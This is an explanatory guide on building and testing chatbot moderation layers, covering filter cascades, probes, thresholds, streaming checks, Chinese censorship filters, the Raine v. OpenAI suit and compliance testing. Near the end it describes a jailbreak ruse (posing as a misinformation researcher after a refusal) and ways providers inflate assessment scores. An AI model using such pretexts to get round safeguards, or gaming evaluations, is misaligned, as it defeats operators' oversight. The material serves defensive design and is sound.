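The pair has a recall of 95%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a precision of about 49%, the same as the better filter in the first table. The second filter sees 5.1% of messages. If the second filter costs 100 times as much per message as the first, the pair costs about 6% as much as running the second filter on every message.

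The second filter never checks the 100 violations that the first filter misses, so improving the second filter won't catch them. A keyword list is a poor first stage on its own because it misses any violation that uses other words. It is safer to pass to the second filter every message that either the list or a small classifier flags. The 2% has to be measured on permitted messages that the first filter flagged. A supplier's figure from ordinary messages will be too low, because the two filters tend to make mistakes on the same messages, just as a model and its filter often fail on the same requests.

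Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured the savings from a two-stage design at Anthropic. They started with separate input and output classifiers, then tried three replacements. The jailbreak column counts serious jailbreaks by people Anthropic recruited to attack the systems.

| System | Computing cost | Refusals in real traffic | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts |
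|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

A classifier that read the question and answer together used more compute but halved the refusals. A redesign then cut compute by a factor of 5.4. It put a smaller classifier in front, which sent about 10% of traffic to the larger one, and used a newer version of the larger classifier. The newer version needed a third of the compute, so the rest of the redesign accounts for a factor of about 1.8.

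The last row replaces the small classifier with a probe. While a model writes, it computes large sets of numbers for each token, and a probe takes a weighted sum of them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. Because the model has already computed these numbers, the probe adds little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-weight model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion weights.

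A single odd token could set off a simple probe, so its output was averaged over 16 tokens during training. In the final system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for that traffic weighted the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. This combination worked better than two separate classifiers because the probe and the classifier shared fewer errors. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

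The example operator could build a probe because it runs the weights itself, but it would have to retrain the probe whenever it changed the model. It also shouldn't expect the same error rates, because Anthropic's system screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a narrow subject that few people ask about, while a content law may cover dozens of common ones. The jailbreak rate in the last row is based on one success in about 198,000 attempts, so the improvement over the row above is uncertain.

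### Set a threshold for each category

Guards are often overconfident, so 0.5 is a poor default threshold. Lek and colleagues put the average gap between confidence and accuracy at about 14 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 9 for their own guard. The operator therefore has to set the threshold using its own traffic.

An operator can set a threshold based on the false-positive rate it can accept. For a rate of 0.1%, it scores 100,000 random messages, and reviewers read the few hundred with the highest scores and set aside the real violations. The operator then places the threshold so that about 100 permitted messages score above it. With a sample of 10,000 messages, the threshold would depend on about ten of them, and the true rate could easily differ from the target by a third through chance alone.

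It is important to exclude real violations when calculating the false-positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Requests for help with weapons of mass destruction are so rare that nearly all of those flags were probably wrong, so the total flag rate was a good substitute for the false-positive rate. In the example app, however, 0.1% of messages break the standard, or 10,000 a day. A 0.1% limit on *all* flags would also allow only 10,000 a day, so the filter would have to miss one violation for every innocent message it flagged.

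The rates also add up across categories. If the app had a separate filter for each of the 31 Chinese risks, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and independent errors, together they would flag

1 − 0.999³¹ = 3.05%

of permitted messages, or about 305,000 a day. To keep the total at 0.1%, the filters could average only about 320 wrong flags a day each. Sharing that allowance equally would be a poor choice, because mistakes matter more in some categories than in others.

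If a score has been corrected so that it works as a probability p, there is a simple rule for the threshold. Let M be the harm from missing a violation and F the harm from a wrong flag. Flagging is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

p > F / (F + M).

The threshold depends on the category and on what the flag does. Showing a crisis line unnecessarily does little harm. If the operator judges that missing a suicidal user is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 1 / 20, or 0.05. Wrongly blocking a question before the model answers does more harm, and a miss at that point matters less because the output filter can still stop a dangerous answer. If a wrong block is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4 / 5, or 0.8. The painkiller question scored 0.60, which is between the two thresholds, so the user gets an answer with a crisis line beside it.

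## Place the filters and decide what follows a flag

What happens to the painkiller question depends on where the operator places its checks and what each flag triggers, as well as on the thresholds. If the operator checks only the question, it can't take the model's answer into account. Checking the whole answer gives it more information, but the user may have already read the answer by then.

### What each position can see

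| Position | What the check reads | Delay for the user | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | The message, perhaps with earlier turns | One check, or none if the model starts at the same time | Blocks alarming questions that the model would have handled safely |
| After web search | The pages and files the product has fetched | Longer, because there is more text | Blocks a harmless question because a fetched page mentions a forbidden subject |
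| While the answer appears | The answer so far | Usually under a second | Judges a sentence before the model has written its context |
| After the full answer | The question and the complete answer | The whole writing time, if the app holds the answer back | Comes too late, if the app doesn't |
| Across the conversation | Weeks of messages, or their scores | None, if it runs in the background | Reacts late, or treats an old crisis as a current one |

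The operator can hide most of the input filter's delay by starting the filter and the model together and holding the model's first words until the filter finishes. If the filter takes 0.3 seconds and the model needs 0.5 seconds to produce its first word, the user waits no longer than without the filter. The operator pays for some answers that nobody sees, but the filter flags few messages, so the waste is small.

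A flag on a web page calls for a milder response than a flag on the user's own message. Suppose the app searches the web to answer the painkiller question and finds five pages, one of which is a forum thread that encourages overdoses. The app can drop that page and answer from the other four. Blocking the whole exchange would leave the user without an answer because of something a stranger wrote.

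A check across the conversation can catch a pattern that no single message reveals. A simple version keeps a running total for each user,

S = 0.8 × (previous S) + p,

where p is the guard's score for the newest message. Suppose three messages in a row score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for self-harm. None of them would reach a threshold of 0.8, but the total goes from 0.30 to 0.64 to 1.01. If the app acts when the total reaches 1, the third message triggers a response. A user whose messages all score 0.1 never gets above 0.5. The factor of 0.8 makes old messages fade, and the operator has to choose how fast. If they fade too slowly, someone who recovered in spring still gets crisis messages in autumn.

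### Answers that appear as they are written

Chatbots usually show an answer word by word, so the user can start reading while the model writes the rest. This makes an output filter harder to use. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second, so a typical 400-token answer takes 8 seconds, and each output filter check takes 0.3 seconds.

| Method | First text appears after | Forbidden text can stay on screen for |
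|---|---|---|
| Show everything and check at the end | No added delay | Up to 8.3 seconds |
| Hold the full answer until the check is done | 8.3 seconds | Not shown, if the check catches it |
| Check each sentence before showing it | 0.8 seconds | Not shown, if the check catches it in time |
| Score every token and show text 16 tokens late | About 0.3 seconds | Not shown, if the score rises within 16 tokens |

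**Buffering by sentence** means holding each sentence until the filter has checked it. The model writes a 25-token sentence in half a second, and the filter then takes 0.3 seconds to check it. The filter checks each sentence while the model writes the next, so the delay doesn't build up, and the last sentence of a response that takes 8 seconds to write appears after 8.3 seconds. A slower filter can keep up if the operator runs several checks at once. With a guard that takes 0.87 seconds, as Roblox Guard did, the first sentence would appear after about 1.4 seconds.

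The 400-token answer now gets 16 checks instead of one, so wrong flags add up as they do across categories. At 0.1% per check, with independent errors, the filter interrupts

1 − 0.999¹⁶ = 1.6%

of permitted answers. The real figure should be lower because successive checks mostly read the same text. Even so, the operator should set its threshold by counting wrong flags per answer instead of per check.

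Sentence checks also lack context. A school essay might quote a separatist leader's call to leave the country and explain in the next sentence why the campaign failed. A filter that stops the answer at the quotation blocks a permitted essay. The filter can also miss a secession leaflet, because each sentence may look harmless by itself. Giving the filter the whole answer so far helps with the leaflet but not with the essay, because the model hasn't yet written the explanation when the filter checks the quotation.

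**Token-level checking** scores each token as the model produces it. The probes in Anthropic's system and one version of Qwen3Guard work this way. With the same averaging over 16 tokens, one token that scores 0.95 among fifteen that score 0.1 gives an average of 0.15, and the answer continues. If the app shows text 16 tokens behind the model, the user waits about a third of a second longer, and the average has time to rise before the user sees the passage.

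If the filter flags text that is already on screen, the app has to withdraw it. The user may have read or copied the text by then, and its disappearance draws attention to it. Withdrawal is also a weak defence under the Chinese rule that providers must stop transmitting illegal content, since the app has already transmitted it. A voice assistant can't take back a spoken sentence. An image generator has an easier task because it can check the finished picture before showing it.

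The operator can show most answers as the model writes them and hold back only answers to questions that the input filter gave a raised score. If 5% of messages get a raised score, the average added delay is 0.05 × 8.3, or about 0.4 seconds, though the users in that 5% wait the full 8.3 seconds.

### Judge the question or the answer

An input filter runs before the model answers, so it can't check whether the answer is harmful. A model with good safety training responds to many alarming questions with a refusal, a warning or sound general advice, and blocking those questions prevents no harm. Li and Zhan (2026) argue in *Safe Responses Matter* that judging the question alone is the main cause of over-blocking by guards for models that take both pictures and text. They built a guard called OutGuard that judges the answer instead.

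Like a probe, OutGuard reads the main model's internal numbers. For each layer of the model, a small classifier combines the numbers for all the tokens of an answer into a weighted average,

z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_N h_N,

where hᵢ stands for the numbers at token i and aᵢ is the weight of that token. The weights add up to 1. Training pushes most of the weight onto a few tokens, because a harmful answer usually contains many harmless words. A final step turns z into a verdict for the layer. The layers that did best in validation then vote.

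This guard differs from earlier ones mainly in its training labels. Five language models voted on whether each *answer* was harmful, so a dangerous question counted as safe if the model had refused it. Li and Zhan tested the guard on two open-weight models, LLaVA 1.6 and Qwen 3.5. Each pair of figures in the table lists LLaVA first and Qwen second.

| Guard | Safe cases blocked | Harmful answers missed |
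|---|---|---|
| LoD, as published | 63% / 64% | 0.3% / 0% |
| LoD, retrained on answer labels | 11% / 13% | 9.5% / 0.3% |
| ProGuard, which reads the finished answer | 65% / 69% | 19% / 20% |
| OutGuard | 7% / 6% | 5.5% / 1.2% |

The two LoD rows are the best evidence for the argument because the guard is the same and only its training changed. Over-blocking fell by about fifty percentage points on both models. After the change, the guard missed many more violations on LLaVA but hardly any more on Qwen. ProGuard checks finished answers and still blocked about two thirds of the safe cases, so moving a filter to the output isn't enough if the filter can't classify answers accurately.

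The comparison favors OutGuard because over-blocking is defined here as stopping a dangerous question that the model would have refused anyway, so the user loses little. Over-blocking also rose to 21–26% on unfamiliar data. On harmless questions worded to sound alarming, OutGuard still blocked 58% with LLaVA and 63% with Qwen, which would be unacceptable in a public product.

OutGuard took an average of about 0.2 seconds per decision, compared with 3.7 for ProGuard, and needed 1.4 gigabytes of extra memory. The formula uses every token of the answer, so an operator should expect to hold the text back until the model has finished, although Li and Zhan describe the decision as coming before the answer is complete.

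The example app should therefore use its input filter only for requests that no answer could make acceptable, and leave the rest, including the painkiller question, to the output filter. The operator could train a guard of this kind on the answers its reviewers have already labelled.

### Five Chinese services in March 2025

The fullest account of where working products place their filters is *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, for a total of 240 queries. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, they sent each query five times to five services with web search switched on, in a new chat each time.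 They counted only blocks by filters outside the model, not refusals the model had learned in training.

| Service | Queries blocked at least once, of 240 | Where the blocks happened |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 (78%) | 79% at the output |
| Kimi | 117 (49%) | 53% at the output, 32% after search |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) | 62% at the output |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) | 74% at the input |
| Doubao | 14 (6%) | 89% at the input |

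All five services work under the same law, yet the most restrictive blocked 13 times as many queries as the least restrictive. Doubao blocked few queries, but its model may have refused some of the other 226 or answered them with an official position. The researchers chose questions to trigger the filters, so the percentages don't measure how often the services block ordinary queries.

When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a query at the input, it did so in all five runs. In both Chinese scripts, all four blocked a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and another about "May 35th", code for 4 June, the date of the killings there. Baidu-Chat blocked at the input only once. It usually began a search first, and for ten queries it stopped before any results arrived.

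The filters blocked different queries depending on the language, which an operator might not expect. Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty at the input when they were asked in English, but usually answered both when they were asked in Chinese. DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao each blocked the same queries in both Chinese scripts and a largely different set in English. This could happen if a company wrote a separate list for each language and nobody compared them.

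Output blocks were much less regular. Counting each service and language separately, 349 queries triggered an output block at least once, but only 29 of them (8%) did so in all five runs. The model writes a different answer each time, and the filter catches only some of them. If each answer to a question has a 50% chance of being blocked, all five will be blocked only 3% of the time. If the chance is 90%, all five will be blocked 59% of the time. The most consistent blocks therefore came from questions that are hard to answer without a sensitive term. For example, DeepSeek blocked its own answers to "Who is the leader of China?" because they named Xi Jinping.

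Three of the services also blocked some queries after the search returned results but before the answer began. Kimi did this 121 times across 30 queries, and Baidu-Chat 69 times across 28. Excluding input blocks, DeepSeek answered 22% of queries when it had searched the web and 88% when it hadn't. The fetched pages may have led the model to write things its filter forbids, but DeepSeek determined when to search and may have done so mainly for the more sensitive questions. Baidu-Chat, by contrast, answered far more often after a completed search.

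When the services withdrew text, it had often already reached the user's device. An operator that must keep content from users therefore can't count a withdrawn answer as undelivered.

Ablove and colleagues ran a smaller test from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025 and found the same consistency in input blocking. The services were applying Chinese filters to people outside China. These results describe early 2025, and all five services changed during the research. When Ablove and colleagues presented their work, they noted that Baidu-Chat had started to host DeepSeek's models.

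### Match the response to the flag

Blocking is only one of the things an operator can do with a flag.

| Response | Where it fits | What happens if the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Content that no version of the answer could make acceptable | The user loses an answer |
| Prepared answer | Subjects where the exact wording matters | The user gets a text that misses the question |
| Rewriting | A good answer with one forbidden part | The meaning may change without the user knowing |
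| Crisis referral | Signs of suicidal thoughts | The user sees a phone number they don't need |
| Warning | Borderline content, or a first breach | The user may start to avoid lawful subjects |
| Suspension | Repeated and deliberate misuse | The user loses the account and its history |
| Human review | Severe or unclear cases | A stranger reads a private conversation |
| Report to authorities | Child abuse images, threats to life | Police or relatives confront an innocent person |

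About half the flags from the app's two-stage filter are wrong. That error rate is tolerable if a flag shows the user a crisis line, and might be tolerable if it triggers a refusal, but an operator that suspended accounts on single flags would suspend thousands of innocent users a day. More serious responses need more evidence, such as a higher score, several flags or a person's judgement.

Prepared answers let a lawyer or doctor approve the text in advance. For the painkiller question, a pharmacist could write a short list of dangerous combinations, and the app would show it whenever the output filter caught a risky answer. Rewriting is more flexible but slower, because the model has to produce a second answer and the filter has to check that one too. In the example, producing the second answer takes up to another 8 seconds.

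A product can also show a warning with its answer. Baidu-Chat and Qwen sometimes left a sensitive answer on the screen and added a notice, such as a suggestion to change the subject. The user still sees the whole answer, so a notice can't satisfy a law that forbids the content itself.

Suspension can protect people other than the user. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). His former girlfriend had sued, alleging that he used the chatbot to harass her and that it fuelled his delusions about her. Suspension is less effective when the user can quickly open a new account. Chinese operators, who must have suspension rules, have an advantage here because many services in China tie accounts to a verified phone number.

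American law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they learn of to a national clearing house, and China requires providers to report illegal content. Reporting self-harm is more contested. According to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, OpenAI said after the Raine lawsuit described below that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, though the policy may have changed since. By contrast, China's rules for AI companions require the operator to contact a guardian or emergency contact when a life is at risk.

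### A flag with no action behind it

Suppose the example app counts as a companion chatbot in California, so it must refer suicidal users to help. A user writes that they don't want to be alive any more, and the guard model scores the message at 0.92 for self-harm. The filter has done its job. The user may still get no referral, for several reasons:

- The filter writes the flag to a log, but nobody has connected the log to the display.
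- The input filter blocks the message, and the user sees the app's standard apology with no crisis line.
- The model writes a kind answer that includes a crisis number, and the output filter withdraws it because it mentions suicide.
- The app adds the number to text chats, but the user is in voice mode.

A test of the guard model would reveal none of these faults. The share of suicidal messages that lead to a referral on the user's screen is

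reach = r × a × d,

where r is the filter's recall, a is the share of flags that set off a referral, and d is the share of referrals that the app actually displays. With values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98, reach is 0.84. Of 1,000 such messages, 162 get no referral, although the filter missed only 50. A perfect filter would raise reach to just 0.88, so the operator would gain more by fixing the connection between flag and referral.

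The operator should therefore log the flag, the referral and its display as separate events. This also helps with California's annual count. If the model gives the crisis number in its own words and the layer adds another, an operator that counts carelessly would record two referrals or none.

Tobey and colleagues explain that under Oregon's law, operators must use clinical expertise to decide what "additional intervention" follows when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. An app that shows the same hotline number after the first message and the tenth would have trouble meeting that duty. To respond differently to later messages, the app must check the whole conversation for earlier referrals.

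### Raine v. OpenAI

A lawsuit in San Francisco centers on this gap between detection and action. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his family sued OpenAI that August. The events came before California's companion-chatbot law, so the family relies on other legal grounds.

In their *First Amended Complaint*, the family allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image he sent. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. They say OpenAI already had ChatGPT refuse requests for copyrighted text, and that it could also stop dangerous conversations, redirect users to help and send messages to human reviewers, but its systems never stopped any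 of his conversations.

They also allege that the last image he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, although he had discussed suicide for months. If so, the image check also failed, and a check that considered the earlier conversation might have caught the risk. OpenAI has acknowledged cases where its classifier underestimated the severity of what a user wrote, according to Briefly.

In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had told ChatGPT that he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

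Both accounts could be accurate. A model can recommend help 100 times because of its safety training while the moderation layer around it takes no action. According to Fortune's (2025) summary, the family itself says ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. The harder questions for a court are what OpenAI should have done after the twentieth or hundredth flag, and whether that would have changed the outcome.

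The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the family wants ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when they turn to methods of suicide or self-harm, and also wants age verification and parental controls. Ending the conversation would stop the model from giving more details, but it would also cut off people in distress and people worried about a friend. Under a narrower rule, the model would refuse to discuss methods but keep the conversation open and offer a human counsellor. This relies more on the model, which has to behave well for the rest of the conversation, and the family alleges that ChatGPT failed to do so.

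No court has yet decided these questions. In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine among the cases. The latest step on record came on 4 August, when the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, as reported in MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

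More suits are arriving in the meantime. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight state complaints of October 2026 share lawyers and long identical passages, and it counts five new private complaints in the same period. The legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### What reviewers can read, and what they should

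Human review is the usual answer to an unreliable filter, but the number of reviewers it requires limits its use. The app's two-stage filter produces about 19,500 flags a day, which take 325 hours to read at one minute each. If a reviewer can read for six hours a shift, the operator needs 54 reviewers every day, or a staff of about 76 if each works five days a week. With a false-positive rate of 1% instead of 0.1%, it would need more than 300 reviewers a day.

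Few operators will pay for that, so most will have to choose which flagged messages human reviewers read. A sensible approach is to review the most severe categories in full and a random sample of the rest. Suicidal messages belong at the front of the queue, but the app must show a crisis line automatically, before a reviewer decides whether the case needs more.

The work is also hard on the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a suit by moderators who said that reading and watching violent material had harmed their mental health. A chatbot's reviewers see similar material in individual users' private conversations. One minute per flag is also optimistic for self-harm, where a reviewer may need to read days of messages to judge the risk.

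Users often tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else, and a flag can lead to a stranger reading them. In the example, half of the users whose messages are read this way have broken no rule. The operator can limit the intrusion by hiding names, showing reviewers only the messages around the flag and deleting reviewed text after a fixed period. The running total described earlier requires storing only one number per user, which reveals far less than weeks of conversation. But a high self-harm score attached to a name is still sensitive health information, and the operator has to protect it as such.

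Records of blocks can leave the conversation. Ablove and colleagues found that Doubao kept a connection open to servers in China. The connection carried its change-of-subject notices, conversation identifiers, and the user's country and network address. Such a record could affect a user who asked about a banned subject more than losing the answer would.

### Notice and appeal

The five Chinese services told users different things about a block. Qwen showed a content security warning that identified whether the input or the output was the problem. DeepSeek showed a notice that the question was beyond its current scope. Doubao's refusal looked like an ordinary answer, although a separate notice suggested another subject. Baidu-Chat sometimes cut the answer off, in some cases after a word or two, so a user could easily have mistaken the block for a technical fault. None of the notices the researchers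 reproduced offered a way to contest the decision.

A refusal in the model's own voice is the most misleading of these, because the user can't tell whether the model lacks the information, has learned to withhold it or wrote an answer that a filter then removed. Anthropic's practice of labelling an answer with the name of the substitute model is clearer. An operator worried that detailed notices help people probe the filter can name the broad category, such as "medical safety", without revealing which words set off the flag.

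Rights of appeal are patchy. Article 15 of China's Interim Measures requires providers to offer an easy way to complain, publish the procedure and its time limits, and tell people the result. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users reasons and a complaints procedure when they remove users' posts or suspend their accounts. Lawmakers wrote these rules with users' own posts in mind, and it is unclear whether they cover an answer that a chatbot withheld in a private conversation.

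There is little public evidence on how often chatbot users appeal or win, but an operator can collect its own. If the example app wrongly blocks 9,990 messages a day and users press a "this was a mistake" button for 2% of them, it receives about 200 appeals a day, which a few reviewers can read in full. Each successful appeal is a labelled false positive for retraining the filter. Appeals over-represent confident users, and people who asked about something embarrassing will seldom complain, so the operator still needs its random sample.

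An appeal also takes time. A user about to take two painkillers needs the answer within a minute, so winning an appeal the next day won't help. For urgent subjects, the block notice should direct the user to another source of help, such as a poison control line or a pharmacist.

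## Test the product and document the result

The example app's operator still has to test whether the model, the filters and the responses to each kind of flag work together, and in China and California it also has to convince others that they do. This requires separate tests of the bare model, the moderation layer and the finished product, because a good result for one can hide a serious fault in another.

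### Test the model, the layer and the product separately

| Test | How the operator runs it | What the result shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Sends questions with every filter off | What safety training achieves by itself | What users will see |
| Layer alone | Gives the filters messages and answers that people have labelled | Recall and false-positive rate | Whether a flag leads to any action |
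| Whole product | Types questions into the app from an ordinary account | What reaches a user's screen | Which part caused a failure |

Suppose two products each let through 1% of forbidden requests. The first has no filter, and its model fails on 1% of them. The second has a model that fails on half of them and a filter that catches 98% of those failures. Tests of the finished products would give the same result, but if the filter broke down for an hour, the second product would let through half of the forbidden requests it received in that time. Testing the model without the filter reveals this risk.

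Separate tests of an app's model and output filter don't reliably predict how the whole app will perform. Suppose those tests predict that 5 violating answers will get through, but testers using the app count 30. The operator can run the filter again on those 30 answers. Any answers it flags suggest that the connection between the filter and the display is broken, while those it passes can be used as examples for retraining.

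The product test needs the most questions because failures should be rare. If n independent questions produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 / n, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that level, the operator can claim a failure rate below 0.3% after 1,000 questions without a failure, but needs about 3,000 to claim a rate below 0.1%.

### The Chinese assessment

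An appendix to the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard describes the assessment, for which the provider builds three banks of questions. Each bank must cover every language and medium the service supports, and the provider must update it at least once a month.

| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 2,000 | 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks; 20 for each of the other 14 | At least 1,000 checked by people, and at least 1,000 checked by software | At least 90% clean in both checks |
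| Questions to refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 risks | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 20 for each of 13 subjects, such as history, customs and health | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

Of the 2,000 content questions, the minimums for individual risks account for 1,130 (50 questions for each of 17 risks and 20 for each of another 14). The provider chooses the subjects of the other 870. A refusal would normally pass the content test, so over-blocking counts against the product only in the bank of questions it is supposed to answer.

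A model built for one field gets an exception. Its provider can leave irrelevant subjects out of the bank of questions the model should answer, but has to include them in the bank of questions it should refuse. If the operator presented the example app as a purely medical service, the app could refuse a question about the Ming dynasty, and answering it would lower its test score.

The refusal tests are among the model tests and measure "the model's refusal rate". Read literally, they exclude the filters, as the content test does, so an input filter could block every question about Chinese history without those blocks counting toward the 5% limit.

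Assessors check the moderation layer mostly by reading documents. They read technical documents to see whether the service has a way to detect forbidden input, and they check that the provider has published its suspension rules. They also compare the number of monitoring staff with the size of the service and interview some of the staff about their duties. The appendix doesn't require anyone to measure a filter's recall or false-positive rate. Intellectual property is the only content risk that assessors have to test by typing questions into the service.

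Regulators fill some of this gap with their own tests. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that Chinese officials question companies' models on political topics and President Xi Jinping. One company failed the first round without learning why and passed after some guesswork. Keeping the test secret makes it harder to prepare for, but failing a company without explanation doesn't help it find the fault.

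Providers also aim above the published minimums. Bit Wise reports that the compliance company NetEase recommends a content bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97% on questions the model should refuse.

### What a sample of 1,000 questions can show

A sample gives an estimate of the model's true rate, which is the share of clean answers it would give to all the questions of this kind that testers might ask. The usual 95% margin of error is

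margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the share of clean answers and n is the number of questions. With p = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the margin is 1.9 percentage points, so a score of 90% fits a true rate anywhere from about 88% to 92%.

| True rate of clean answers | Chance of scoring at least 90% on 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

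A model with a true rate of 89% passes about one time in six, and a model at 91% fails about one time in eight. The appendix doesn't limit how often a provider may draw a new sample. With four independent draws, the model at 89% would be more likely than not to pass at least once.

The refusal tests are less precise because they use 300 questions, which gives a margin of error of 2.5 points at 95%. A model that wrongly refuses 7% of permitted questions still passes about one time in ten.

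A provider has to pass every test, so the assessment is stricter than any single pass mark. A model whose true rates exactly equal the pass marks in both content checks and both refusal tests would pass all four only about 9% of the time, if the results were independent. The model therefore needs to perform above the pass marks, with a true rate of about 91.5% to pass one content check 19 times out of 20.

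A model can also pass overall while failing every question on one subject. If separatism has the minimum of 50 questions in a bank of 2,000, a sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 would lose 2.5 percentage points, and would still pass if at least 92.3% of its other answers were clean.

A model can also do badly in one language without losing much of its total score, since the appendix sets no minimum number of questions for each language. If a tenth of the questions are in English and the model fails half of those, its score drops by only five points.

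The operator should therefore calculate a result for each risk and each language, and add questions to any group that has only a few. If a model passes all 25 questions on separatism, its true failure rate on that subject could still be as high as 11%. With 300 questions and no failures, the upper limit falls to 1%.

### When the provider writes its own exam

The Chinese standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model, then test it again. This is a sensible way to train a model, but the second test is a poor measure if it reuses the same questions. The standard gives the training and assessment banks different names but doesn't clearly require providers to keep them separate.

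Suppose the example model gives forbidden answers to 15% of new questions. The operator trains it on the 2,000 questions in its content bank, and the failure rate falls to 4% on those questions but only to 12% on questions the model has never seen. The model now passes a test drawn from the bank, but it would probably fail one that somebody else had written.

A provider can also raise its score without changing the model. If it fills the 870 free places with questions the model never gets wrong, the model can fail one in six of the other 1,130 and still score 90.6%. Providers have to file their question sets with the authorities, so an official could notice this, but only by reading the questions closely.

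The operator can get a more reliable result by asking people outside the training team to write several hundred questions and keeping these from everyone who trains the model or edits the filters. The set still becomes a little more like training data each time the team sees which questions the product failed and fixes those failures, so it needs new questions at regular intervals.

### Why a good score says little about determined users

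A question bank measures an average over questions that the tester chose, but a determined user will try many wordings to find one that works. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting a forbidden answer, someone who tries 100 wordings has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Suspension rules reduce this risk by limiting how many attempts a user gets.

Bit Wise points out that the Chinese tests consist of single questions and answers and don't require red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break a system's safeguards. It gives a hypothetical example of what such tests could miss. A user asks about the Tiananmen Square protests, and the model refuses to answer. The user then claims to be studying foreign misinformation and asks for examples of the false stories, and the model lists what foreign media reported. According to Bit Wise, this trick is too simple to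 work on real Chinese services, which usually close a chat after a refusal. A separate Chinese standard on machine-learning security may cover part of this problem.

Direct questions and jailbreaks can produce very different results, as they did when DeepSeek tested R1 without its moderation layer. The operator of the example app should give a few skilled testers a fixed amount of time, perhaps a week, and record what they tried as well as what worked. The report should list their success rate on a separate line because it doesn't estimate what ordinary users will see.

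### The answer depends on the judge

Someone or something has to decide whether each answer breaks the content standard. Software is the only practical judge for thousands of answers, but its mistakes affect the result. The share of answers it marks as violations is

observed = v × r + (1 − v) × f,

where v is the true share of violations, r is the judge's recall and f is its false-positive rate. If 12% of the model's answers are violations and the judge catches three quarters of them, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the observed share is 9.4%. A model that should fail the 90% test passes it, and a bigger sample would only make the wrong figure more precise.

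A test of the whole product must not use the output filter's guard model as the judge. Every answer that reaches the tester has already passed that guard, so if the same guard judges the answers at the same threshold, it will find no violations, however many there are.

A comparison of web and programming interfaces shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Researchers usually test a model through its programming interface (API) because software can send the questions. The public uses the web page or app, which may add a different system prompt, different settings and extra filters. In October 2025, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and ChatGPT with GPT-5 through both the web interface and the API, using 100 statements, 20 each on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other sensitive subjects.

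Two of the researchers judged the pairs of answers together. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the same pairs, and a small trained classifier called DeBERTa judged each answer by itself. The table gives the share of answers that each judge labeled as moderated.

| Judge | Gemini, API | Gemini, web | ChatGPT, API | ChatGPT, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 55% | 57% | 58% | 60% |
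| GPT-4o | 75% | 84% | 69% | 74% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 81% | 13% | 86% |
| DeBERTa | 89% | 78% | 26% | 86% |

The interface made a difference of two points when the human judges did the scoring, but 36 points for Gemini and 73 for ChatGPT when Claude did. With DeBERTa as the judge, the result for Gemini reversed and the API appeared stricter.

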